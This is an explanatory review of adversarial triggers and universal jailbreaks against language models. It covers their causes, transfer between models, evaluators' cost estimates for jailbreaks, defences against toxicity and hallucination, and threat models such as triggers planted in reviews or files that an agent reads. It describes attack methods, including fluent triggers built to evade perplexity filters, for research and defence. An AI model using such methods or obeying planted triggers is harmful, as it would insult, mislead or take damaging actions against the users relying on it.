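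Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built altered images that fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Standard attacks carried over 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's images labeled 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, versus 23.7% for one trained on standard attacks. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never ruled this out, and that their theory would predict attacks that neither carry over nor teach a new model anything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that exploit such quirks "adversarial bugs".

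### Applying the idea to text

The dataset shortcuts in SNLI fit the definition of a non-robust feature. The word "nobody", for example, helps predict the label, and an attacker can add it to any sentence. Unlike gibberish triggers, it is a readable word, and people can understand why it matters.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether unreadable text can carry meaning. They used two small models to search for garbled versions of ordinary passages that the models could turn back into the originals. Five other models, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about the garbled passages. On passages about invented things, they averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 98% for the normal text and 54% for a version with shuffled words and stray symbols. On simple maths problems, they averaged 54% for the garbled text, 88% for the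 normal text and 27% for the shuffled version.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. These models performed about as well as those trained on readable instructions. For Llama 3 70B, the average score on one set of tests was 74.8% with garbled instructions and 76.0% with readable ones. It was still 62.7% with random tokens in place of the instructions, so the answers accounted for much of the learning.

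The main limitation of this study is that the garbled passages kept many of the original words. The models seem to have picked out those words and worked out their order from the question. Performance was much worse when the researchers excluded the original words from the search. This shows that models can read very noisy text, but it's weak evidence that a trigger with no relevant words has a hidden meaning.

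Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens but represents each position in a text with 4,096 numbers. Ordinary text activates few features at a time, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that never occur naturally. If 40 unrelated features each overlap with a feature for abuse by 0.05, activating one adds only 0.05 to the signal for abuse, but activating all 40 adds 2.

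Superposition could explain why triggers look like a jumble of unrelated words. Three experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples, but they used toy models and an image classifier. Whether it also causes text triggers has not yet been tested.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check.

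| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts in the training data | Word counts alone produce triggers, and a model trained without the shortcut resists them |
| Position in the internal space | Moving the model's state in the same way, without a trigger, has the same effect |
| Real but fragile patterns | A new model learns something true from triggered texts, and the triggers also work on it |
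| A quirk of one set of weights | The trigger fails on a newly trained copy of the same model |

The geometric account is compatible with the others because it describes what happens inside the model, while the others are about where the weakness comes from. A shortcut learned from the data, for example, would have to appear somewhere in the model's internal space.

Repeating the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with a universal trigger would be difficult. If every altered text contained the same trigger, a new model could learn to recognise it and ignore the rest of the text, so researchers would need many different triggers for each label.

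A trigger that makes GPT-2 produce racist text also worked on a larger GPT-2 and on OPT-350M, which a different company trained. The trigger therefore probably depends on something the models share, such as similar training text, rather than on a quirk of one model's weights. Subhash and colleagues note that the models they saw triggers transfer between also split text into tokens in the same way.

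### Universal over inputs or over models

A trigger may be called "universal" because it works across inputs or because it works across models. One that works on 90 of 100 requests to one model but only 3 of the same requests to a second is universal over inputs but not over models.

Early results suggested that triggers might work across many inputs and carry over to other models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal image patterns also worked well on other networks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported optimised suffixes that worked across many harmful requests and partly on commercial models.

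Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the second kind of universality on 13 open models. They measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled, using a classifier to judge the replies. They tested the triggers on the same requests they had used to build them, which should have made success easier.

The results depended heavily on the method of safety training. Six of the models, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, were trained on preferences (comparisons of better and worse replies). Triggers built on other models hardly worked on these six, and for three of them the average increase was zero. Triggers did not carry over even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Triggers built directly on the larger version raised its rate by an average of only 4 percentage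 points.

Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were much more vulnerable, with some exceptions. To isolate the effect of the training method, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the same Llama 2 base. Without a trigger, these models looked fairly safe, giving harmful replies to between 0.2% and 4.8% of harmful requests, but triggers built on them soon succeeded. Triggers built on the imitation-trained models also generally worked on new requests, including requests for hate speech, but they did not carry over to all models.

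Meade and colleagues reproduced Zou and colleagues' success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't dispute the earlier measurements, but their study refutes the claim that such triggers transfer reliably to other models. They tested only one kind of attack and stopped each search after 24 hours, so they can't rule out that a determined attacker could find a trigger that transfers reliably.

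Similarity between models may explain some of the mixed results. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models using 10,329 adversarial prompts. They measured similarity by checking whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together. If 50 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct neighbours, or a third.

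Angell and colleagues found no weak transfer between very similar models, while less similar pairs varied widely. When they made one model more similar to another, attacks carried over better, so similarity appears to be a cause of better transfer. But they scored transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, so two models that resisted almost every attack could still get a high score. Most of their prompts also differed in kind from the gibberish triggers.

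### Universal attacks in 2026

Evaluators now usually test for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways past a chatbot's safeguards. A universal jailbreak must work across many requests but need not work on more than one model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. For certain kinds of request, though, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

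In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. He attributes the gain to engineering work on safeguards, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Protection was also uneven, with about 5 hours needed to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies distinguishes universal jailbreaks from a single toxic reply, which is much easier to get.

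*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, compares four leading models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

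These costs apply only to FAR.AI's own tools and to attackers with little expertise. FAR.AI held back some attacks and warns that a model that passed may still be vulnerable. The tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

Neither evaluator's summary gives a separate success rate for meaningless triggers like those of 2019, so the results don't show whether such triggers still work on leading chatbots. They also provide little evidence about abuse or false statements, because FAR.AI tested requests for dangerous help. The 10-minute figure suggests that companies may guard less carefully against other harmful content.

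## What reduces these outputs, and at what cost?

Developers can clean a model's training text, steer or filter what it writes, block suspicious prompts, or teach it to abstain. In one 2021 experiment, an output filter cut the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text from 44% to 5%. Filtering the training text also reduced toxicity, but it made the model worse at handling text by and about minority groups. Most measures against hallucination reduce wrong answers but leave more questions unanswered.

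### Detoxifying GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tried five ways of making GPT-2 less toxic:

- A word filter gives every word on a list of slurs and swearwords a probability of zero.
- Vocabulary shifting raises the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text.
- Labelled training continues GPT-2's training on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers then put the non-toxic label in front of each prompt.
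- Clean-text training continues GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents only.
- Gradient steering uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal state as it writes. Before each token, the program nudges that state in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity.

The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The last column covers text that GPT-2 generated without a prompt.

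| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Labelled training | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Clean-text training | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Gradient steering | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The word filter takes little compute but achieves little, since people can be abusive without using a listed word. Training on clean text takes more compute at the start, but the finished model writes as fast as before. Gradient steering slows every reply. It took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 for ordinary GPT-2.

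Gradient steering was so slow that Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt with it, compared with 25 for the other methods. It therefore had fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 0.17 chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 attempts would become 0.37 in 25. Prompts differ, so the comparable figure is between 0.17 and 0.37, and gradient steering may not have beaten clean-text training.

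No detoxification method reliably prevented toxic output. Every model in the study, detoxified or not, wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more for each of the same 327 prompts.

### Filtering the training text and the output

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared filtering a model's training data with filtering its outputs. Their model had 1.4 billion weights and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. When the researchers did no filtering, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

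They first removed pages that Perspective API scored above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. Keeping 85% of the pages reduced the figure to 28%, and keeping only the cleanest 22% reduced it to 17%.

The output filter left the model unchanged. It scored each continuation with a separate toxicity classifier and returned the first one that scored below 0.01, or the least toxic of four if none did. This reduced the figure to 5% for non-toxic prompts, and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. Combining it with the strictest training filter reduced the figures to 1% and 8%, respectively. Gradient steering alone only reduced them to 25% and 76% on this model.

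Human raters agreed that the methods made the model less toxic, but after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

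### What detoxified models lose

Training on less text makes a model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, Welbl and colleagues' model performed about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was, so a casual user might not notice that the model had got worse.

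Filtering also worsened predictions more for some demographic groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women than on text about men. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

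A likely cause is that the classifier wrongly flags harmless pages by or about a group, which leaves the model fewer such pages to learn from. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem when they varied the dialect and the groups mentioned in the prompt. They blame accidental associations in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, much like the dataset artefacts that made some triggers work.

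An output filter can do similar harm without much increase in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Suppose the model gives a text x the probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability a(x). The filtered system then produces x with probability p(x)·a(x)/Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate and can't exceed 1. If a(x) is never below ε, the new probability is at least ε·p(x), so the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln ε, or −(ln ε)/n per token.

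For example, a filter that rejected 99% of all texts about actresses would have an ε of 0.01. On texts of 100 tokens, it would raise the loss by at most 0.046 per token. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 per token even on the least toxic pages. Welbl and colleagues' output filter raised the loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, but they warn that such small differences between groups don't show that a filter is fair.

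### Safety training and output classifiers since then

Safety training lowers toxicity without discarding most of the training text, but Zhang and colleagues' comparison of small open models suggests that the protection is much weaker when the input is hostile.

It is harder to say how much output classifiers now add, because OpenAI's estimates for ordinary use cover only the model's own replies. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence of stronger safeguards is about requests for dangerous help, not abuse.

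### Flagging nonsense triggers

The original trigger search looks only for tokens that produce the wanted output, so it has no reason to prefer readable ones. This makes its triggers easy to detect. A program can run an incoming message through a language model and calculate its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token tᵢ. If a three-token message has probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/5, its perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had been one of 10 equally likely options.

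*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) reports an average perplexity of about 39 for ordinary conversation between chatbots and about 10 million for nonsense triggers. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of only about 50,000. A filter that blocked messages with a perplexity above 1,000 would stop a typical nonsense trigger and let a typical conversation through. It might also block some legitimate messages, such as product codes or text in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

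### Fluent triggers

Mehrabi and colleagues then looked for attacks that such a filter would miss. Penalizing improbable text in the trigger search lowered the perplexity only to about 10,000, but having a dialogue model write attack messages that fitted the conversation lowered it to about 160. A cut-off low enough to catch those messages would also catch many unusual but harmless ones.

The attacks were tested in 100 conversations with DialoGPT, an early chatbot. Half began with neutral topics from Wikipedia and half with posts from Reddit. Human raters found the strongest version of the new attack more fluent and relevant than the nonsense triggers. Each type of attack drew a toxic reply about 20% of the time, so the new one was harder to spot and about as effective.

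The attack worked best when the researchers chose the most toxic of the candidate messages, and worst when they chose the least toxic. A toxicity classifier that checks the user's messages should therefore catch many of the attacks that a perplexity filter misses.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also made readable triggers by restricting the search to common grammatical patterns and penalising improbable text. One type of trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to about 4%. But the phrases included "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which might also make a person think the review was negative, so the result is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than an attack with neutral words would be.

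### Removing the words that provoke abuse

A chatbot can avoid a toxic reply by changing the subject whenever a classifier flags its draft, but the conversation then stops making sense. Mehrabi and colleagues tried to keep it on topic. Their program follows four steps:

1. Check the chatbot's draft reply with a toxicity classifier.
2. If the classifier flags it, find the word in the reply most responsible for the high score.
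3. Find the word in the user's message that did most to produce that word, and hide it from the model.
4. Write a new reply, and repeat the process if the classifier flags that one too.

The defence removed every toxic reply in the main test, according to the program's own classifier, usually after hiding a single word. This result is less impressive because the program keeps hiding words until that classifier no longer flags the reply. When the researchers attacked the chatbot by hand, one round of the defence removed 70% of the toxic replies.

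In a further test, GPT-2 continued the 100,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. One round of the defence reduced the number of toxic texts by 81% as measured by its own classifier, but by only 31% as measured by Perspective API and 23% by a third classifier. The lower figures probably better reflect what a reader would notice.

Human raters judged the new replies more relevant than abrupt changes of subject, though they rated only 27 conversations for each defence. The method adds computation whenever the classifier flags a reply. It may also fail when a sentence is abusive but contains no offensive word.

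### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data so that the model learns to answer correctly despite them. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this with a film-review classifier. In each round, their program searched for triggers that made negative reviews look positive, added them to correctly labeled training reviews, and retrained the classifier. The 100 rounds took about two hours.

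| Training data | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus copies with triggers added to 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus copies with triggers added to all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| After the first training, only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 12% to 48%, but the table comparing the classifier before and after adversarial training gives a starting point of 3.0%. The 12% matches the result of a separate attack with readable triggers.

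The best version lost no accuracy on ordinary reviews, but triggers still made it mislabel about half of the negative ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues saw considerable random variation, so repeating the experiment may rank the three versions differently. Their classifier was tiny compared with a chatbot, and classifying reviews is much simpler than writing text.

Yao and colleagues consider adversarial training the most effective defence against attacks in general, but too expensive for large language models. Other kinds of training may help. Meade and colleagues found that triggers built on other models hardly worked on chatbots trained on human preferences.

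### Refusing when the first token is uncertain

Yao and colleagues tried a low-compute check against the prompts they had built to make chatbots state falsehoods. Vicuna-7B usually gave most of the probability to a few first tokens when replying to a normal question, but spread it more widely after an attack. They measured this spread with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible first tokens, where p is each token's probability. If one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the entropy is about 0.33. If five tokens have 20% each, it is about 1.6.

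With a limit of 1.6, the chatbot answered all the normal questions and refused 46.1% of the gibberish prompts and 61.5% of the altered questions. A higher limit lets more attacks through, and a lower one blocks normal questions.

The check needs no extra training and almost no extra computation, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers probably used 26 questions, and the percentages match 12 and 16 out of 26. Even if all 26 normal questions passed, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 11%. The researchers also chose the limit used in the reported results after seeing how these same prompts behaved.

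The first token also reveals little about whether an answer is true. Vicuna's correct and false answers about Apple both began "The founder of Apple is". The check is probably better at detecting strange prompts than false statements, so it may rarely catch a confident wrong answer to an ordinary question.

### Training a model to admit doubt

The probabilities of all the tokens in an answer are more informative. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) averaged the log-probabilities of these tokens and used the result as the model's confidence. Correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones in 73% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model.

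They then trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions on which their confidence had been lowest. Nobody had to mark the training answers as right or wrong. On 700 new questions, the method worked about as well as training on marked answers.

The share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. If it originally answered every question, then out of 100 questions it went from about 56 correct answers and 44 wrong ones to about 32 correct and 6 wrong. It avoided 38 errors and lost 24 correct answers, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Asaria and colleagues report a ratio of about 7 to 1, presumably from a setting where the model abstained less.

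Smaller models paid more. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 8% of the questions after training, and 28.6% of those answers were still wrong.

The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes confidently. In one analysis, a model answered 36% of all questions wrongly but too confidently for the method to flag. The method could even reinforce such errors, because it trains the model to imitate its own confident answers.

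### Stating the penalty for errors

Most tests reward guessing, so making a model more cautious may lower its scores. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means telling the model how the test will score wrong answers and abstentions.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, a model with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average by answering. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, this is true at any confidence above zero. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, the model's confidence must be above 50%, 75% and 90% respectively.

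The experiment's prompts expressed the same rule as a reward for abstaining. For a penalty of 3, for example, a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the best strategy is the same.

Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on the same four models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions as in their test of accuracy grading, using the same consistency check. The check normally makes a model abstain if its two answers disagree. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

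The table gives average scores multiplied by 100. In each cell, the first number is the score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
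| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowers this score because it can only withhold answers, which loses a point when the answer was correct and gains nothing when it was wrong.

A modest penalty for wrong answers is enough to stop a test from discouraging this kind of caution. When the rule was not stated, the check removed about 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers per 100 questions and about 19 of its wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the check changes the score by 19L − 10, so it raises the score once L exceeds about 0.5. For the other three models, the threshold is between about 0.2 and 0.4.

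Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22, about as much as the check did without a stated rule. With penalties of 3 and 9, the check again improved every model's score, but without the check all four models scored below zero even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

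The gains with no penalty are weaker evidence for open rubrics because they come from choosing the better of two answers. That method might have raised ordinary accuracy just as well, but the researchers did not try it there.

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scored 20.6% and the more cautious GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its caution had made it look less knowledgeable than it was.

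The check takes extra computation and misses errors that the model repeats. Open rubrics are easy to add to a test, but people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be, so a model that behaves well under a stated rule may still guess too readily in ordinary use. The experiment also tested finished models, so it did not show that training or selecting models with open rubrics would reduce hallucinations.

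### Retrieval and search

In retrieval, a program searches the web or a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can then read a fact it never learned, such as an obscure person's birthday. Retrieval addresses one of the main causes of hallucination, but it adds a search to each question and makes the answer depend on what the search returns.

A model that searches for documents before answering can still give a false answer if the search finds the wrong document, the document is false, or the model misreads it. Legal research tools and Google's AI Overviews have made such errors.

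Models do better on some narrow tasks. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study of possible Alzheimer's drugs, used a model to classify the evidence in scientific abstracts using only the text supplied. Researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found no fabrication, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The task also left little room for invention, since the model only had to choose a category for each abstract. The model disagreed with human experts on 18% of the abstracts, each time calling evidence neutral that the experts considered positive.

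None of these results shows how much search reduces hallucination in a leading chatbot. Measuring that would require asking the same model the same questions with and without search. Search also can't answer every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that some birthdays are not listed anywhere, so even a model with a perfect search engine would need to abstain when it couldn't find the answer.

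## What does a provoked failure show about ordinary use?

A successful trigger shows that a model can produce a bad output. Whether an attacker could get that output from a real product depends on the attacker's access and the product's safeguards. The trigger shows very little about how often ordinary users will see such output, because a model can fail far more often on difficult prompts than in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking broke the company's harassment policy on 21% of difficult prompts, but in only about 0.06% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

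### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The weakest claim to draw from a provoked failure is that the model can produce the output. Almost any output is possible in principle, so an experiment needs a control to show more than that. Wallace and colleagues had one for their GPT-2 trigger, which ends with the name of a racial group, because the name alone rarely led to racist text. Yao and colleagues' false answers are weaker evidence because many of their prompts contained a hint of the answer.

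A model's ability to produce an output also matters more when an attacker would have trouble getting that output elsewhere. This is true of working instructions for making a dangerous chemical, but not of an insult or a made-up birthday, which anyone can write.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training can make outputs improbable but not impossible. A trigger can also reveal these outputs.

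A claim about attackers needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, a claim that a defence works may be impossible to disprove. The same is true of a claim that an attack is dangerous. In the GPT-2 experiment, the attacker wanted racist text, had the model's weights and could put six tokens at the start of the prompt. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually has no access to its weights, and transfer from open models is unreliable. Researchers would therefore have to show that the attack works on the finished product, including its filters, and takes no more effort or money than a real attacker would spend.

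For ordinary users, the number of failures in N exchanges is about

N × [(1 − f) × u + f × s]

where f is the share of exchanges that are attacks, s is the attack success rate, and u is the failure rate in all other exchanges. A trigger experiment measures only s. Suppose there are a billion exchanges a day and s is 60%. Attacks cause 600 failures a day if one exchange in a million is an attack, but fewer than one if only one in a billion is. Neither number depends on u, which researchers can learn only from a sample of ordinary conversations.

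### Two calculations

Nobody will come across the six-token GPT-2 trigger by accident. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens allow about 1.6 × 10^28 six-token sequences. If people typed a billion of these at random every day, they would take about 4 × 10^16 years on average to hit a particular one, which is roughly three million times the age of the universe.

People might still come across some other trigger, because many may exist. Nobody knows what proportion of sequences are triggers, but if it were one in ten billion, there would be about 1.6 × 10^18 of them, and a billion random sequences a day would include one about every ten days.

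People rarely type gibberish, but some triggers are ordinary words, which people type often. The word "nobody" was enough to mislead models that compare sentences. Some of the web sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected led all five of their models to write highly toxic text, although no one had designed the sentences to do so.

The risk to ordinary users depends on how likely they are to type any of the inputs that cause a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated this kind of probability for three very small models and eight artificial kinds of input. They chose output tokens that appeared for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be useful. The best method was importance sampling, which favours inputs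 that are especially likely to cause the output, then gives them less weight to correct for this.

A very rare failure can still happen often. If a failure has a probability of one in ten million per exchange, a billion exchanges a day will produce about 10^9 × 10^−7 = 100 failures a day. That volume is realistic. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has more than a billion active users, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues write in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day.

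Testing could easily miss such a failure. A test of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing one would need about 30 million conversations.

The result of this calculation depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries in the same way, using three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the second adds other replies that should have been refusals, and the broadest also adds gibberish. The ratios between models' failure rates changed with the definition. Severity matters too, since 100 usable sets of instructions for a weapon among a billion replies would be a far more serious problem than 100 rude replies.

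### The sceptical case

Someone who works hard to make a chatbot abusive expects the result, is usually the only person who reads it, and could find worse with a search engine in seconds. Matt Fredrikson, who worked on the 2023 suffix attack with Zou, accepted part of this argument. He said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that the direct harms of making a chatbot produce objectionable or toxic text "may not be especially severe" at the moment.

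Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that many researchers justified their work on security grounds but assumed unrealistic attackers. In one popular scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. They reply that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. They looked for a compelling example of a real system that someone would have to attack with changes too small for people to notice, and found none.

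Their criticism was mainly about images, and its point about invisible changes doesn't apply to text triggers, which are easy to see. But it is still reasonable to ask whether the attacker has an easier option. Someone who wants to spread hate speech usually does, as Mishkin also argued.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Chatbots are vulnerable to a similar attack. Angell and colleagues asked five small safety-trained models 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 replies to each question, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the questions.

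With that many samples, even rare mistakes by the automatic judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful reply. For another model, Olmo 3 7B, only 17.9% did, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's harmless replies. An attacker who can sample enough replies may not need a trigger.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, wrote in the same paper that he disagreed with part of the argument. He argued that, for security, the number of inputs that cause errors usually matters less than whether those errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the 1.6 × 10^28 sequences, since Wallace and colleagues found a working one after trying only a tiny fraction of them, because gradients guided the search.

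Goodfellow also thought it unrealistic to assume either that attackers are always present or that they never are. In one comparison of image classifiers, the one trained to resist attacks was better than the ordinary one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

### When someone else reads the output

The sceptical case is weaker when one person supplies the trigger and another reads the output. Many systems process text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and product reviews. An attacker could hide a trigger in a review, and a chatbot that summarises reviews might then insult a shopper or make a false claim about the product. A universal trigger suits this attack because the attacker need not know what the shopper will ask. Wallace and colleagues attacked reading-comprehension models this way, putting the trigger in the paragraph and leaving the question unchanged.

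Gilmer and colleagues discuss a similar attack on voice assistants, in which sounds in a television advertisement make a device in someone's home place an order or unlock a security system. They consider this more plausible than the stop sign attack, but note that it fails if the device confirms the command aloud and someone is there to hear it. Whether a planted text trigger would work also depends on the product, so researchers would have to put triggers in documents and measure how often the whole system goes wrong.

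Finding a trigger takes expertise and computing power, but using a published one only takes copying and pasting, so one capable attacker can equip many others. Publication also helps defenders, because a developer can block a known string or train the model to resist it.

Fredrikson was more worried about autonomous systems that attackers might hijack. Such systems are now in everyday use. Williams and colleagues studied about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They note that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, actions such as editing a file or sending a network request. An attacker could hide a trigger in any file or web page that an agent reads, and the resulting error may be an action instead of a sentence. A false statement could then do more damage than an insult, for instance if the agent wrongly describes a file as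 a duplicate and then deletes it.

This is a strong reason to study triggers, but older results, such as a trigger that makes GPT-2 write racist text, don't show that another trigger could make a modern agent send someone's money to a stranger.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Developers can look for rare failures before release by searching for them, as the makers of triggers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that such a search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice and can also miss behaviour that will occur. They instead estimate how close a model comes to failing on a small set of queries and extrapolate to a much larger set.

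The method relies on each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted output. A query that gets a safe reply today may still have a p of 1 in 1,000. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every query in the small set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
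4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) is 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

Suppose the line puts −ln p at 12 for the worst query in 100 and 6 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then halves −ln p, giving 3 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.5 for the worst in 100,000. These four values correspond to probabilities of about 0.0006%, 0.25%, 5% and 22%. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore show no failures even though a failure is likely in a larger deployment.

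Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of numbers of queries, 72% of their forecasts of the worst query's probability were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

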